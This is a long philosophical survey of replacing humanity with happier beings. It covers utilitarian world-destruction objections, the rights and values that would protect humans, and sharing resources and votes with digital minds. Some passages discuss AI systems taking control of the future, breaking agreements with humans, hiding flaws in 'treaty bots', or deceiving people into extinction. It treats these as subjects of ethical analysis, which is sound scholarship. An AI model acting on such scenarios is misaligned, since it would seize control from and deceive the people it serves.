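Simon Knutsson's argument about violent replacement begins with the old objection that strict negative utilitarianism, on which only suffering counts, implies that we should destroy the world. The philosopher Karl Popper had suggested that we should demand the least avoidable suffering for all instead of the greatest happiness. R. N. Smart replied in *Negative Utilitarianism* (1958) with the example of a ruler whose weapon could destroy the human race instantly and painlessly. Everyone alive would otherwise suffer at least a little before dying naturally, so a negative utilitarian ruler would have a duty to reduce suffering by using the weapon.

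Smart thought this would be wicked. A classical utilitarian could explain why by pointing to the happiness the victims would probably have had. Smart concluded that the positive form of utilitarianism "does better in these matters".

This explanation works only if nothing makes up for the lost happiness. Knutsson (2019), in *The world destruction argument*, describes a case he calls Suboptimal Earth, in which someone can kill everyone and put happier beings in their place, such as sentient machines. Suppose the options are these:

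| Option | Happiness | Suffering | Happiness minus suffering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave everyone alive | 100 | 20 | 80 |
| Kill everyone | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Kill everyone and create happier beings | 1,000 | 50 | 950 |

The negative utilitarian chooses the second option and the classical utilitarian the third, so both kill everyone. If the second option is unavailable, the negative utilitarian spares humanity, because replacement would increase suffering from 20 to 50, but the classical utilitarian still kills everyone. In a further case, Suboptimal Paradise, nobody suffers, and a classical utilitarian would have to kill everyone to gain a single unit of happiness. Pearce had made a similar comparison between the two theories.

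Knutsson claims this shows that nobody can use Smart's objection as a reason to prefer classical to negative utilitarianism, not that classical utilitarianism is false. The philosopher Dale Jamieson described the replacement problem in 1984, but according to Knutsson, academics have barely mentioned it since, while still citing the objection to negative utilitarianism.

Knutsson also thinks the classical utilitarian's killing is harder to accept. People often approve of killing that prevents something worse, as when a vet puts down an animal in agony or the police shoot someone who is about to commit a murder. Creating new happy beings does not seem a good enough reason to kill anybody. This is a fair point about ordinary cases, but Smart's ruler would also kill people who have good lives and want to keep them, which is very different from ending an animal's agony. On Knutsson's own view,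 no experience is better than neutral, so the dead would lose nothing good. Most people will disagree, but his comparison of the two theories does not depend on this view.

At least one classical utilitarian, Torbjörn Tännsjö, has welcomed the idea of successors to humanity. In a 2016 newspaper article that Knutsson translates, he imagined a starry sky in which "each light that twinkles towards you is a blissful robot". He may have had a peaceful replacement in mind. Knutsson replies that a negative utilitarian could describe future torture just as vividly and ask why we should not step down to prevent it.

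### Defences that both theories can use

Utilitarians usually point out that murder has bad side effects, such as grief and fear. But if everyone dies at once without warning, nobody is left to grieve or be afraid. The remaining side effects depend on the theory. A negative utilitarian has to consider that wild animals would go on suffering without us, or that intelligent life might evolve again and spread suffering through space, while a classical utilitarian has to consider that the replacement might fail.

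Uncertainty about the result makes killing harder to justify but does not rule it out. In the example, suppose that the choice is now or never and that a failed replacement leaves an empty world. The expected value of trying is then higher than that of sparing humanity if the chance of success is above

80 / 950 = 8.4%

If failure would fill the world with suffering worth −950, the chance of success has to be above 54%. Knutsson accepts that a careful, peaceful approach is plausibly best for a classical utilitarian, but someone might eventually be confident enough to act.

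Knutsson doubts the common assumption that killing everyone would be easier than killing and replacing them, and that negative utilitarianism is therefore more dangerous in practice than classical utilitarianism. Nuclear war would probably leave survivors, and he thinks a pathogen that killed everyone would be extremely difficult to make. He considers advanced AI one of the most feasible causes of extinction, but it might well create vast numbers of new sentient beings. A negative utilitarian would see this as a risk of astronomical suffering, while a classical utilitarian might see it as the goal. Knutsson concludes that the two theories are about equally likely to ever imply that someone should kill everyone in real life.

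Another defence appeals to cooperation. Anyone with unusual values has good reason to respect what other people want, since they can help or obstruct. A more exotic version of this argument treats your choice as evidence of what similar decision-makers elsewhere in a very large universe will do. If you kill everyone for the sake of your values, you should expect more of them to do the same for values you abhor. Knutsson finds that both arguments help the two theories equally. The first also depends on nobody being so powerful that they hardly need anyone else's cooperation. In the EA Forum discussion *How do most utilitarians feel about replacement thought experiments*, one contributor imagines a totalitarian leader who could replace everyone except a few like-minded allies.

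The last defence appeals to rules. Some utilitarians, such as R. M. Hare, recommend following ordinary moral rules and developing good character, because people who calculate the consequences of every act tend to do worse. A person trained in this way would never kill everyone. But the theory still implies that killing everyone would be right if it had the best results. Knutsson adds that if vast amounts of well-being are at stake, it might be best for at least one president or dictator to be willing to kill. If utilitarians should ever calculate, a choice about the whole future is an obvious time to do it. Negative utilitarians can adopt the same rules for the same reasons, but the same objections apply.

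### Why one person can stand in for another

These defences all concern the consequences of killing people, and none of them gives the victims any importance beyond their contribution to the sum. Suppose a woman would enjoy 40 more units of well-being if she lived. Someone kills her painlessly and creates another person who enjoys 40 units instead. The total is then

V − 40 + 40 = V

On the total view, a victim's loss counts in full, but someone else's gain can offset it. If killing a woman deprives her of 40 units of wellbeing and allows a newcomer to exist, the killing is permissible if the newcomer enjoys 40 units and required if the newcomer enjoys 41. Philosophers call this replaceability. It rarely matters in ordinary life, because murder does not create a new person and people can have children without killing anyone. It matters when there isn't room for both people, so the argument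 for replacement needs the premise that resources are finite.

Replaceability also reverses the total utilitarian's judgment of voluntary extinction. Torres (2025) notes in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction* that the nineteenth-century utilitarian Henry Sidgwick called a universal refusal to have children "the greatest of conceivable crimes". Sidgwick was imagining that nobody would exist afterwards, but if happier machines would take our place, his theory would imply that people should refuse to have children.

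### Reasons that concern particular people

One can deny replaceability by holding that well-being matters because it matters to someone. The simplest person-affecting view counts only people who exist or will exist anyway. On this view, the woman's death is a loss to her, and the newcomer's existence does not compensate for it. The view forbids killing people to replace them, but it permits people to choose extinction by not having children, because the children who are never born are not worse off.

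Many philosophers prefer a less extreme claim, that adding a happy life makes an outcome neither better nor worse. Mogensen, in his report on the value of human survival, explains an odd consequence that the philosopher John Broome discovered. His example involves only a small loss to an existing person, but the same steps work for a killing. Compare three outcomes:

- A: one human has a full life at level 5, and there are no machines.
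- B: the human has the same life, and there are also ten machines at level 0.1.
- C: someone kills the human early, which reduces the life to level 1, and there are ten machines at level 1.

B is not worse than A, because it only adds lives worth living. C is better than B, because the same individuals exist in both, and C has a higher total (11 against 6), shared equally. So C can't be worse than A, because then B, which is worse than C, would also be worse than A.

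By similar reasoning, C is not better than A either. Adding lives of neutral value keeps the harm to the human from making the outcome worse, which is why Broome calls such neutrality "greedy". This version of the view therefore removes the reason to replace people, but its ranking of outcomes does not rule out killing them. To forbid the killing, its supporters need a further principle about how we may treat people, such as a ban on harming one person merely to create another.

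In *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, Beard and Kaczmarek (2019) question the usual assumption that merely possible people have no claim to be created. If such people did have claims, even voluntary extinction might wrong someone. But possible machines might then have claims too, and they could far outnumber possible people.

### Rights against being killed

Mogensen leaves rights aside because he is asking which outcomes are better, and a right can forbid an act that would lead to a better outcome. If people have a right not to be killed, nobody may kill them to make room for happier beings. Presumably, nobody may starve them by taking what they need to live, either.

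This does not forbid extinction by choice. Elizabeth Finneron-Burns, whom Torres quotes, uses a theory in which an act is wrong if it breaks a principle that nobody could reasonably reject. People can reasonably reject a principle that lets others kill them. But she argues that nobody could reasonably reject a principle that allowed extinction only when it did no involuntary harm to living people. David Benatar, who thinks it would be better if no more people were born, makes the same distinction. He accepts a "dying-extinction", in which people stop having children, but rejects a "killing-extinction". Shiller's plan meets both philosophers' conditions.

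Many people who believe in a right not to be killed allow exceptions when enough is at stake, such as killing one person to save a million. If the happiness of newly created machines could justify an exception, the right would not protect people from being replaced, since the machines could vastly outnumber the people alive today. A defender of rights can reply that only preventing serious harm justifies an exception, and that no one is harmed if the machines never exist.

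How people come to choose extinction also matters. Torres imagines a superintelligence that persuades everyone to stop having children, so that humanity disappears over about 120 years. If it used good arguments and no coercion, Torres thinks that people who consider extinction bad only because of the suffering and early deaths it causes would have no grounds for complaint. If it deceived people, their choice would hardly be voluntary, and they could complain that it had violated their rights.

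### The value of humanity and its projects

Others hold that humanity is valuable in itself. Johann Frick argues in *On the survival of humanity* (2017) that keeping humanity going is the right response to that value. Mogensen connects this with G. A. Cohen's conservative view that we should keep valuable things even when we could replace them with something better. A museum, for example, would not burn a good painting to make room for a slightly better one. This view explains why many people want humanity to continue for a very long time but do not want to make the population as large as possible.

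If Frick is right, we have a strong reason to avoid extinction, whether violent or voluntary. But the value of the species does not by itself rule out killing nearly everyone, because the species would survive in Shiller's small communities. Anyone who wants to protect individual people as well as the species must also appeal to rights, or something like them.

Mogensen has several doubts about this approach. Frick wants to combine the value of humanity with the neutrality of adding happy lives, but greedy neutrality can cancel out good things as well as bad ones, including the good of humanity's survival. Humanity may also not deserve this kind of loyalty. Robert Nozick wrote that after the Holocaust it would no longer be a special tragedy if humankind ended, and humans have destroyed many other species that a conservative should have wanted to keep. It is also unclear what counts as human.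 A conservative would probably care about likeness to people today, so scanned human minds living in virtual bodies might qualify, while Shiller's redesigned creatures might not.

Perfectionists value excellence in pursuits such as art and science, apart from anyone's well-being. On one version, excellence means fully developing the capacities central to human nature, which seems to favour keeping humans. But Mogensen finds it more plausible to average such achievements than to add them up. A long decline could then make human history worse than if it had ended earlier, just as a film director's career might have been greater if it had ended after the masterpieces. Perfectionism therefore doesn't reliably give a reason to oppose either kind of extinction, especially if the successors would achieve more.

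The projects of living people may be a firmer basis for prolonging our species. Toby Handfield argues that the main reasons to do so come from the attachments and projects of its last few generations. Someone might be working on a cure for their grandchildren, or want their language and songs to outlive them. Killing these people would wreck their projects, which also give them good reason not to choose extinction. But a generation that no longer cared about such projects would not have these reasons. Handfield expects that impartial reasons will eventually favour ending the species, and that our descendants may face a tragic conflict between those reasons and their own attachments.

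Anyone who thinks humanity ought to continue must also say who has to have the children. If nobody in a future generation wants any, they violate no one's rights by letting the species end, but forcing them to become parents would violate theirs. Shiller appeals to reproductive autonomy to explain why people may keep having human children even when machines would have better lives, but that autonomy also allows people to stop having children.

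## Sharing the world with digital minds, 2020 to 2025

People who claim reproductive freedom for themselves would find it hard to deny it to a conscious machine that reasons as well as they do. But the machine might be able to copy itself in seconds, so humans could become a tiny minority without anyone harming them or persuading them to die out. In their 2020 paper, Shulman and Bostrom discussed how humans could live alongside such machines, whose claims to resources might be much stronger than ours.

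Shulman and Bostrom call a being that is superhumanly efficient at turning resources into well-being a "super-beneficiary", since "utility monster" could be offensive. A "super-patient" is a being whose interests count for more than a human's because it has a higher moral status. Some philosophers think nothing can have a higher status than humans. Others, such as Shelly Kagan, think status depends on psychological capacities, which a machine could have to a superhuman degree. Shulman and Bostrom concentrate on super-beneficiaries because this only requires them to assume that digital minds can have at least the same status as humans.

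### Nine paths to superhuman welfare

The paper lists nine ways in which digital minds could get more well-being out of resources than humans can. Four matter on almost any theory of well-being. Digital minds can reproduce as fast as someone can supply hardware. They may be cheaper to keep alive, because they need no housing or medicine and can enjoy virtual goods instead of physical ones. They can run faster than a brain, and designers can make them any size.

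Fast reproduction could lead to a great many early deaths among digital minds. A company could delete an outdated mind and immediately run the newest version on the same hardware. The deleted mind might have been psychologically adult and able to live for centuries. If dying young is a serious loss for someone who could have lived long, such minds would have an especially strong claim to the resources that keep them running.

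Running faster matters even on a person-affecting view, because it can benefit a digital mind that already exists. Such a mind could rent twice as much hardware and get nearly twice as many subjective years, until it approached the limits of the technology, whereas a rich human has no comparable way to buy time.

The best size for a mind depends on how quickly its capacity for well-being grows with the resources it uses. If a large mind uses ten times the resources of a small one but has only five times the capacity, ten small minds have twice the capacity of the large one. If the large mind has twenty times the capacity, it has twice as much as the ten small minds combined. Human-sized minds would be the best use of resources only if capacity per unit of resources peaked near our size, and Shulman and Bostrom see no obvious reason why it should. They add that much of the human cortex processes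 detailed vision, yet blind people seem no less aware than anyone else.

Hedonists can add two more paths. Boredom, hunger and habituation limit human pleasure, and engineers could leave these limits out of a digital mind so that it felt good for more of the time. They might also give it pleasures more intense than any human brain can produce. *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, a post on the EA Forum, raises a difficulty for each path. The first is that a mind that never tired of a pleasure might get stuck repeating it, which would be bad if a good life needs a balance of goods, though not on a hedonist view. The second is explaining what makes one mind's pleasure more intense than another's. A commenter replied that some comparisons seem possible. If two brains are identical except that one has less sensitive pain neurons, the same injury presumably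 hurts that one less. But this does not show how much less, so it does not supply the units that Knutsson found missing.

Under a preference theory of well-being, designers could give digital minds wishes that are trivially easy to grant, or very strong ones. Some preference theorists exclude unreasonable wishes, such as wanting to count every blade of grass on the lawns of Princeton. Designers could instead choose reasonable wishes, such as those for love or knowledge, which virtual reality might satisfy with few resources. Strong wishes are harder to make sense of, because a being's utilities compare only its own options and do not show whether it wants something more than another being does. One remedy is to rescale everyone's preferences so that each being has equal influence, but then a thermostat, if it has preferences at all, counts as much as a person. Weighting beings by their bargaining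 power avoids this, but comes close to the principle that might makes right.

The last path assumes an objective-list theory of well-being. A digital mind might start with extensive moral knowledge and never do wrong. It might maintain more and deeper friendships than a human can, or pursue an intricate project without losing interest. The forum post raises the question of whether a mind that maximised one of these goods could also achieve the others.

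The post also points out that fast reproduction would make digital minds numerous, but wouldn't make any single mind a super-beneficiary or make digital minds more efficient as a group. This is a fair correction, but large numbers alone could cause most of the conflicts that the paper describes, and experts seem to expect large numbers before super-beneficiaries. Most respondents to Caviola and Saad doubted that minds with more than a thousand times a human's capacity would matter much within a decade. The median estimate of these minds' share of all digital welfare was 7.5%, and the most common was 0%, though a minority with much higher estimates raised the mean to 23.1%. Doubters saw little commercial reason to build such minds and thought welfare might grow more slowly than computing power. Others thought utilitarians might build them deliberately, and that even a few could outweigh everyone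 else.

The survey's median forecast was that digital minds as a group would match the welfare capacity of a billion humans within five years. The survey counted only minds with subjective experience. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) notes that a digital mind might have strong desires but few or no conscious experiences, and a preference theorist might count those minds too.

### Whether to create them, and what we would owe them

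Any view that places great value on creating good new lives implies that a future without super-beneficiaries would be an existential catastrophe. The philosopher Nicholas Agar, by contrast, concludes that humans have a reason not to create such beings, because once they existed, they would have the strongest claim to scarce resources.

A person-affecting view supports Agar if creating super-beneficiaries would harm people who already exist. But the view does not protect humans born much later. Creating super-beneficiaries would change who met whom and which children were born, so the humans who eventually suffered would not have existed otherwise.

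Shulman and Bostrom reply that a strict person-affecting view also gives us no reason to protect future generations from climate change, an implication most people find unacceptable. According to the forum post, this objection counts against a different claim, that an act can be good only if it makes some particular person better off. One could reject that claim and still hold that creating happy people is neutral. This seems right, so the climate example doesn't settle whether we have a reason to create super-beneficiaries.

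Other views treat happiness and misery differently. On one, we have strong reasons to avoid creating miserable minds but none to create happy ones. On another, we must make sure that the future contains more happiness than misery. If future misery came to −500 units, for example, we would have to create beings with at least 500 units of happiness in total, and doing this with super-beneficiaries would take the fewest resources.

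Greaves and Ord thought moral uncertainty could make the total view dominate. Shulman and Bostrom find it more plausible that this uncertainty should lead us to set aside at least some resources for existing humans.

Once super-beneficiaries exist, they count even on a person-affecting view. A simple utilitarian would then transfer everything to them and let humanity perish, unless humans were still useful. Under many other theories, however, giving away your own property goes beyond duty, and taking other people's is wrong. According to the forum post, this contrast calls for some caution, because at least one philosopher has argued that contractualism, a theory based on principles people could agree to, demands as much giving as utilitarianism does.

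### Basic income and votes

Someone who rejects utilitarianism may still have to share a state with these minds. Suppose a government has $80 trillion a year for a basic income, which gives eight billion people $10,000 each. Then 792 billion digital minds join them, and each can live on $50 a year. An equal share is now $100, so the digital minds live comfortably and the humans starve. If the digital population started at a million and doubled every month, it would reach this size in about 20 months. Giving the money to whoever would benefit most is even worse for humans, because $10,000 could keep one human or 200 digital minds alive for a year.

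The objection in the forum post is that fairness does not require equal payments. Many countries pay disability benefits, and few people think this is unfair to everyone else, so a state could pay humans more because they need more. In the example, paying $10,000 to each human and $50 to each digital mind would cost about $120 trillion, 50% more than the budget. The objection is right about fairness, but the higher payment would protect humans only if the economy grew as fast as the digital population or the law limited reproduction.

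With equal votes, humans would cast 1% of the total, and the majority could rewrite the tax system and property law. This problem does not depend on the machines having feelings. The political philosopher John Rawls counted as a person anyone capable of a sense of justice and a conception of the good. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026), in *Artificial Persons*, argue that an AI could have both capacities without being sentient, though they do not think today's systems have them. Such an AI could split into copies and merge again, so it is unclear how many people it would be or how many votes it should get. Rawls also assumed that nobody would be strong enough to dominate everyone else. Beings who can copy themselves and live indefinitely might not need human cooperation, and so might have no self-interested reason to agree to fair terms.

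Denying digital minds political rights would be hard to justify. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) imagines Emma, an AI with a mind much like an ordinary adult's, who has to live under human laws but cannot vote, own property or choose to enter a contract. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) makes a case for giving digital people some rights, such as owning property and suing humans, but warns that some rights could also make it easier for them to take over.

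Shulman and Bostrom consider several arguments for privileging humans. If a fair agreement reflects bargaining power, humans could claim a large share, but only while they were stronger. Communities might be entitled to favour their own members, as states do when they spend more on their citizens than on poorer foreigners, but people have used similar arguments to justify oppressing other races. And if we may favour those most closely tied into our lives, a digital assistant or colleague might have a stronger claim than a distant human stranger.

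### Equal status under different rules

The paper distinguishes fair rules from prejudice using two principles that Bostrom published with Yudkowsky in 2014. Under the Principle of Substrate Non-Discrimination, two beings have the same moral status if they function in the same way and have the same conscious experience, whatever they are made of. The Principle of Ontogeny Non-Discrimination applies the same rule to beings that differ only in how they came into existence.

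According to the forum post, the first principle is badly named. Someone who believes that only biological neurons can produce consciousness could accept the principle and still give digital minds no rights. The principles therefore help only after people have settled which machines are conscious.

Equal status does not imply identical treatment. Shulman and Bostrom suggest asking which rules we would accept for humans with the same abilities. If people could make a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a machine, states would probably limit reproduction, perhaps by issuing permits or requiring parents to deposit enough money to support each child. If people could duplicate themselves and every copy could vote, the richest candidate could win an election by making the most copies. To prevent this, a person and their 999 copies might have to share one vote.

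This rule works well for fresh copies made to win an election. It is less convincing once the copies have lived apart for fifty years and have different jobs and opinions, since nobody would ask identical twins to share a vote. It also doesn't cover new minds built by a company, because a company has no vote to divide. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, a list of very tentative claims, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) conclude more generally that when someone can mass-produce minds that support any cause, a democracy has to change the rule of one person, one vote or regulate the creation of minds.

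### Three ways to divide the resources

Shulman and Bostrom then compare three policies:

- A: humans get 100% of resources.
- B: super-beneficiaries get 100%.
- C: super-beneficiaries get 99.99% and humans get 0.01%.

For a total utilitarian, C is about 99.99% as good as B. Shulman and Bostrom say that from an ordinary human perspective C may also be at least 90% as good as A. *Summary of 'Sharing the World With Digital Minds'* explains that an economy with vast numbers of digital workers would produce far more than one without them, so even a tiny share could make humans very rich.

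The forum post complains that they never explain the 90%. They presumably mean that extra wealth helps people less the more they already have. But Bostrom had suggested in *Astronomical Waste* that future technology might offer new ways to be happy that take enormous resources, in which case extra wealth would still matter.

A common way to model diminishing returns is to let well-being grow with the logarithm of wealth, so that every tenfold increase adds the same amount. Let today's total wealth score 0, ten times as much score 1, a hundred times score 2, and so on. A share of 0.01% is four tenfold steps below the whole, so it always scores 4 less than having everything:

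| Total wealth as a multiple of today's | Humans get everything | Humans get 0.01% | C as a share of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁰ | 10 | 6 | 60% |
| 2 × 10¹³ | 13.3 | 9.3 | 70% |
| 4 × 10³⁴ | 34.6 | 30.6 | 88% |
| 10⁴⁰ | 40 | 36 | 90% |

The middle rows show what energy alone might allow. The Sun gives off about 2 × 10¹³ times as much power as humanity now uses. Ord's 20 billion reachable galaxies, each with a hundred billion such stars, would give about 4 × 10³⁴ times humanity's current use. If wealth grew in proportion to energy, even the whole reachable universe would leave C just under 90%.

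If the benefit of wealth levels off quickly, 90% is easy to reach. Suppose human well-being is W/(W + 1), where W is human wealth as a multiple of today's. With total wealth at 10¹⁰, humans score almost exactly 1 if they get everything and 0.999999 if they get 0.01%. The claim is therefore plausible for someone who wants health, comfort and a very long life, but not for someone who would always have a use for more resources. Both calculations also assume that the human population stays the same size. Under C, people who hope that humans will multiply and fill the galaxies would lose nearly everything they wanted, because 0.01% of the resources supports only 0.01% as many people.

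Humans could still have good reason to accept C even if it were only 60% as good as A. Suppose total wealth is 10¹⁰ times today's, and that without an agreement one side will take everything. A scores 10 for humans and C scores 6. If B scored 0, humans should prefer C unless their chance of getting A was above 60%. But B would mean human extinction, which is far worse than life today. If B scored −10, humans should prefer C unless that chance was above 80%. A total utilitarian should prefer C unless B was at least 99.99% likely.

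In the *Propositions*, Bostrom and Shulman suggest several minimum shares for humanity, and say that the case for them gets weaker as they get larger. One gives every person a quadrillionth of the accessible universe. On the figures above, that is about two million stars each, but only 0.0008% of the total for eight billion people. Another gives existing humanity about 10%. On the logarithmic scale, with total wealth at 10¹⁰, this share would score 9 out of 10, matching the 90% claimed for policy C, but a total utilitarian would give up a thousand times as much as under that policy. Bostrom and Shulman also see an easy way to trade. A total utilitarian does not care when or where happiness occurs, so humans could use nearby resources while the total utilitarian's share came mostly from distant galaxies.

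### Group prioritarianism

Shulman and Bostrom offer C as a compromise between people with different values. Hong (2024), in *Group prioritarianism*, looks for a theory in which the best outcome itself leaves humans a share. In this theory, only well-being matters and acts are right or wrong only because of their consequences, so that people who hold those views can also oppose replacing humans.

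Hong supposes that the resources for one happy human could instead support ten digital minds, each with a hundred times that human's well-being. On most theories that count only well-being, swapping the human for the ten minds is an improvement, and repeating the swap until no humans remain gives the best world. Giving priority to worse-off individuals does not change this result. If each individual's well-being counts as its square root, a human at level 1 contributes 1, while ten digital minds at level 100 contribute 10 each, or 100 together.

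Hong therefore gives priority to worse-off groups. The goodness of an outcome is

O = g(w_s) + g(w_h)

Here w_s is the total well-being of the super-beneficiaries, w_h is the total for humans, and g is a function that rises more and more slowly. Suppose g is the square root and super-beneficiaries use resources a thousand times as efficiently as humans. If humans get x percent of the resources, then

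O = √(1,000 × (100 − x)) + √x

This is largest when x is about 0.1. If super-beneficiaries are ten thousand times as efficient, the best human share is 0.01%, as in policy C. Hong finds the match striking, but it depends on choosing ten thousand. In general, if super-beneficiaries are k times as efficient, humans should get 1/(k + 1) of the resources. With Bostrom's figures for simulated and biological people, k is 10¹⁵, and all of humanity would share about a quadrillionth of the resources. The *Propositions* would give that much to each person.

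With the square root, human extinction also matters very little. In the example with a thousandfold advantage, O is about 316.4 at the best division and 316.2 with no humans, a loss of 0.05%. A logarithm protects humans much better, because the best division is then half each, however efficient the super-beneficiaries are, and leaving humans with nothing is infinitely bad. But an equal split gives up nearly half of the well-being the resources could produce.

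The result also depends on what counts as a group. If there were 99 kinds of digital mind and each were a separate group, the logarithm would give humans 1%. Hong's theory would become ordinary priority for the worse off if each individual were a group, and something like the total view if everyone belonged to one group. Hong suggests dividing groups by features that explain large differences in well-being, which would separate humans from super-beneficiaries. But Hong thinks we have to decide which groups matter using our judgments about fair distribution, so someone who sees nothing unfair in replacing humans could reject the division.

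Splitting a group can also raise the score without helping anyone. A single group with 1,000 units of well-being scores √1,000, or about 31.6, while two groups with 500 each score a total of about 44.7. Oppressing bald people just enough to make them a separate group would therefore raise the score. To avoid this result, Hong holds that worlds containing different groups are not comparable. On this view, creating super-beneficiaries makes the world neither better nor worse, but once they exist, the world is worse if humanity dies out.

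This solution has serious drawbacks. Creating a new group through oppression no longer makes the world better, but it does not make it worse either. A world in which super-beneficiaries replaced humanity would be worse than one in which the two groups went on living together, but not worse than one in which nobody ever created super-beneficiaries.

The theory can also neglect large numbers of people with poor lives. Hong imagines a few very happy royals and a vast population whose lives are barely worth living but whose total well-being is higher. Under the theory, it may then be better to create one more royal with a merely acceptable life than to double the well-being of everyone in the larger group. Hong might change how the theory adds up well-being within a group, but is also willing to accept the result for the sake of human survival.

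### Keeping the bargain

Even if everyone accepted policy C before creating digital minds, the stronger side could break the agreement later. Shulman and Bostrom suggest creating a large majority of happy digital minds who want to preserve the agreement and who will design their successors to want the same. The *Propositions* add "treaty bots", AIs that enforce an agreement between parties who do not trust each other. The two sides could build the bot together so that both understood it, but the more sophisticated side might hide a flaw in it. Alternatively, the less sophisticated side could design the bot and the other could inspect it. Humans might be able to design a good enough bot early on, but probably not after digital minds had far surpassed them.

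The agreement would also have to survive much more history than a human treaty does. Suppose digital minds think a thousand times as fast as humans and their society has a revolution once every hundred subjective years. Humans would then see a revolution about every five weeks, or 800 in an 80-year life. If each had a 1% chance of ending human property rights, humans would have about a 0.03% chance of keeping those rights for a lifetime. Bostrom and Shulman conclude that human security would require "ultra-stable peace" and equally stable social and economic protections.

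*Comment on Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, a post on LessWrong, accepts the logic of the bargain and extends it to an AI that wants only paperclips. Such an AI would get nearly everything it wanted from 99.99% of the universe, and humans would be immensely rich. The hard part is making the deal and knowing that the other side will keep it. The post points out that humans seldom cooperate with weaker species that have something we want, such as a forest. People who protect animals mostly do so because they care about them, not because the animals can reward or punish them. Digital minds that treated us the same way would keep the deal only if they cared about humans or about keeping promises.

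### Designing minds that agree

Shulman and Bostrom ask whether it would be permissible for designers to try to build that concern into digital minds. Parents teach their children to respect existing customs and institutions. Most people would be more uneasy about genetically engineering a child to respect them, because this bypasses the child's own mind and will.

The paper identifies two differences between children and machines. Parents can leave a child's natural inclinations alone, whereas programmers may have to give a machine some set of goals. An engineered child might also have deeper wishes that conflict with the implanted wish, whereas designers might be able to give a digital mind a "light touch" respect for humans that caused no inner conflict and left it free to get on with its life.

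Agreement produced in this way is weak evidence that the bargain is fair, because a designer could also make a mind that agreed to be miserable. Bostrom and Shulman warn that one unusually compliant mind could copy itself into "an enormous exploited underclass", and they think we should avoid creating minds that are likely to be miserable, even if those minds would approve. Policy C does better by this standard, since the digital minds would be happy and would keep nearly everything.

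Bales (2024), in *Against Willing Servitude*, objects to creating AIs that want only to serve humans, even if they enjoy it and are free to leave, because every aim they have comes from what someone else wants and their makers treat them as tools. Petersen, in *The ethics of robot servitude*, defends designing robots that want to serve. Nobody has to settle this dispute to accept the bargain. Bales accepts that designers can make AIs serve humans to some extent without impairing their autonomy, provided the AIs also have desires of their own. Minds that respected human property and used 99.99% of the resources for their own purposes would be more like citizens than servants.

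Designers would still have to decide how firmly to fix the desire. Bales discusses an account of autonomy on which it is wrong to implant a desire that a mind practically cannot give up. But if digital minds could give up their respect for the bargain, some eventually would, and the bargain might not last. Bales thinks humans remain autonomous despite having a few desires they cannot shed, such as for food and warmth, because they have many other desires. Designers might therefore be justified in making this one desire permanent, but their successors could then find it very hard to change if the original terms proved unjust.

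Designers may not know that they are creating minds. Caviola and Saad asked what proportion of digital minds humans would create intentionally in the first ten years, and the median answer was 37%. Many respondents thought digital minds could emerge as a by-product of systems built for other purposes. Companies would still have trained those systems to pursue goals chosen to make a useful product, without considering whether the result was fair to the mind or safe for the bargain.

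## Machine successors and AI safety writers, 2018 to 2026

If companies train AI systems to be useful but pay little attention to their other goals, one of those systems might take control of the future without bargaining with us. Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training AI from human feedback, asked how bad that would be in his 2018 essay "When is unaligned AI morally valuable?" By "unaligned" he meant AI that is not trying to do what people want. He mostly set aside what would happen to people on Earth and asked whether we could be glad of what such an AI did with the rest of the universe.

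### What would make a successor worth having

Christiano called an AI a "good successor" if he would rather give it control of the world than take a gamble with a 10% chance of extinction and a 90% chance of an aligned AI. If a future with aligned AI scores 100 and extinction scores 0, a good successor must score more than 90. He guessed that an unaligned AI would recover about 25% of the value we lose by failing to align it, though he thought more reflection might move this figure to zero or above 90%. His guess gives unaligned AI an average score of about 25, so most of it would fall well short of 90.

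AIs with an average value of 25 could differ greatly in value, however. If a quarter of the unaligned AIs that people might build were worth 100 and the rest nothing, a civilisation that could not align its AI but could identify the good designs would get 100 instead of 25. Christiano therefore thought "Which AIs are good successors?" might be the most important question in moral philosophy. Hardly anyone had studied it, and an answer would be no use to people who had already handed over control.

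He saw this as a "Plan B". He would much rather build an aligned AI, even if he knew how to build an unaligned one that was probably a good successor. His reason was again option value, since an aligned AI would let people go on thinking before they did anything irreversible.

He also warned against confusing an AI's welfare with the value of what it wants. A conscious AI might deserve kind treatment and still do nothing worthwhile with a galaxy. In the earlier example with 1,000 units of energy, an AI that uses one unit on its own blissful mind and 999 on paperclips produces a total well-being of 1, compared with 10 for a world of humans. In the discussion below the essay, Christiano added that an AI might want things that happened to be conscious, but he doubted that this would produce much valuable experience, since nobody would be aiming for it.

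A total utilitarian has less reason to be confident about that. If the AI ran large numbers of worker minds that got slightly more well-being from each unit of energy than humans do, the total could rise above 10 by accident. *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* suggests that many effective altruists dismiss such futures because they picture a paperclip maximiser, or some other machine with alien or random wishes. It finds no clear answer to whether unaligned AIs would be less likely than aligned ones to be conscious or to create conscious beings. It tentatively concludes that, for a total utilitarian, the value of alignment research is very uncertain and may be close to zero. The research looks much more valuable to someone who wants to preserve the human species or improve the lives of people who already exist.

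Christiano thought people were too quick to trust their sympathies. Those who expect to be happy for our AI descendants usually compare them to children, but he found corporations just as realistic a comparison. He imagined an automated PepsiCo spreading through the universe and maximising something like profit. Designers could also make such a system very good at seeming human, so that anyone who doubted its moral worth would look like a monster. He accepted that people might make the opposite mistake and be cruel to machines that deserved sympathy.

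He described a plan, which he admitted was hopelessly impractical, to show that at least some unaligned AIs would be good successors. We would simulate the Earth until evolution produced a civilisation slightly less advanced than ours, then show its members the real world and give them control of it. If every civilisation did this, each would give up its own world and receive someone else's, which seems better than each running a 10% risk of extinction. Selfish civilisations could cheat by accepting a new world and keeping the old one, so we would first test the simulated people and hand over control only if they would do the same for others. If one civilisation in ten passed, we would need about ten simulations. We might also be in such a test, which would give even selfish people a reason to be generous.

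One commenter objected that predicting how aliens would behave once they had control might be as hard as aligning an AI. But the example does show that Christiano wanted a successor that would have treated us fairly if our positions had been reversed. A total utilitarian would judge the successor only by how much well-being it produced. Christiano called literal total utilitarianism an "unappealing moral theory" and gave it little weight.

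### Being nicer than a paperclip maximiser

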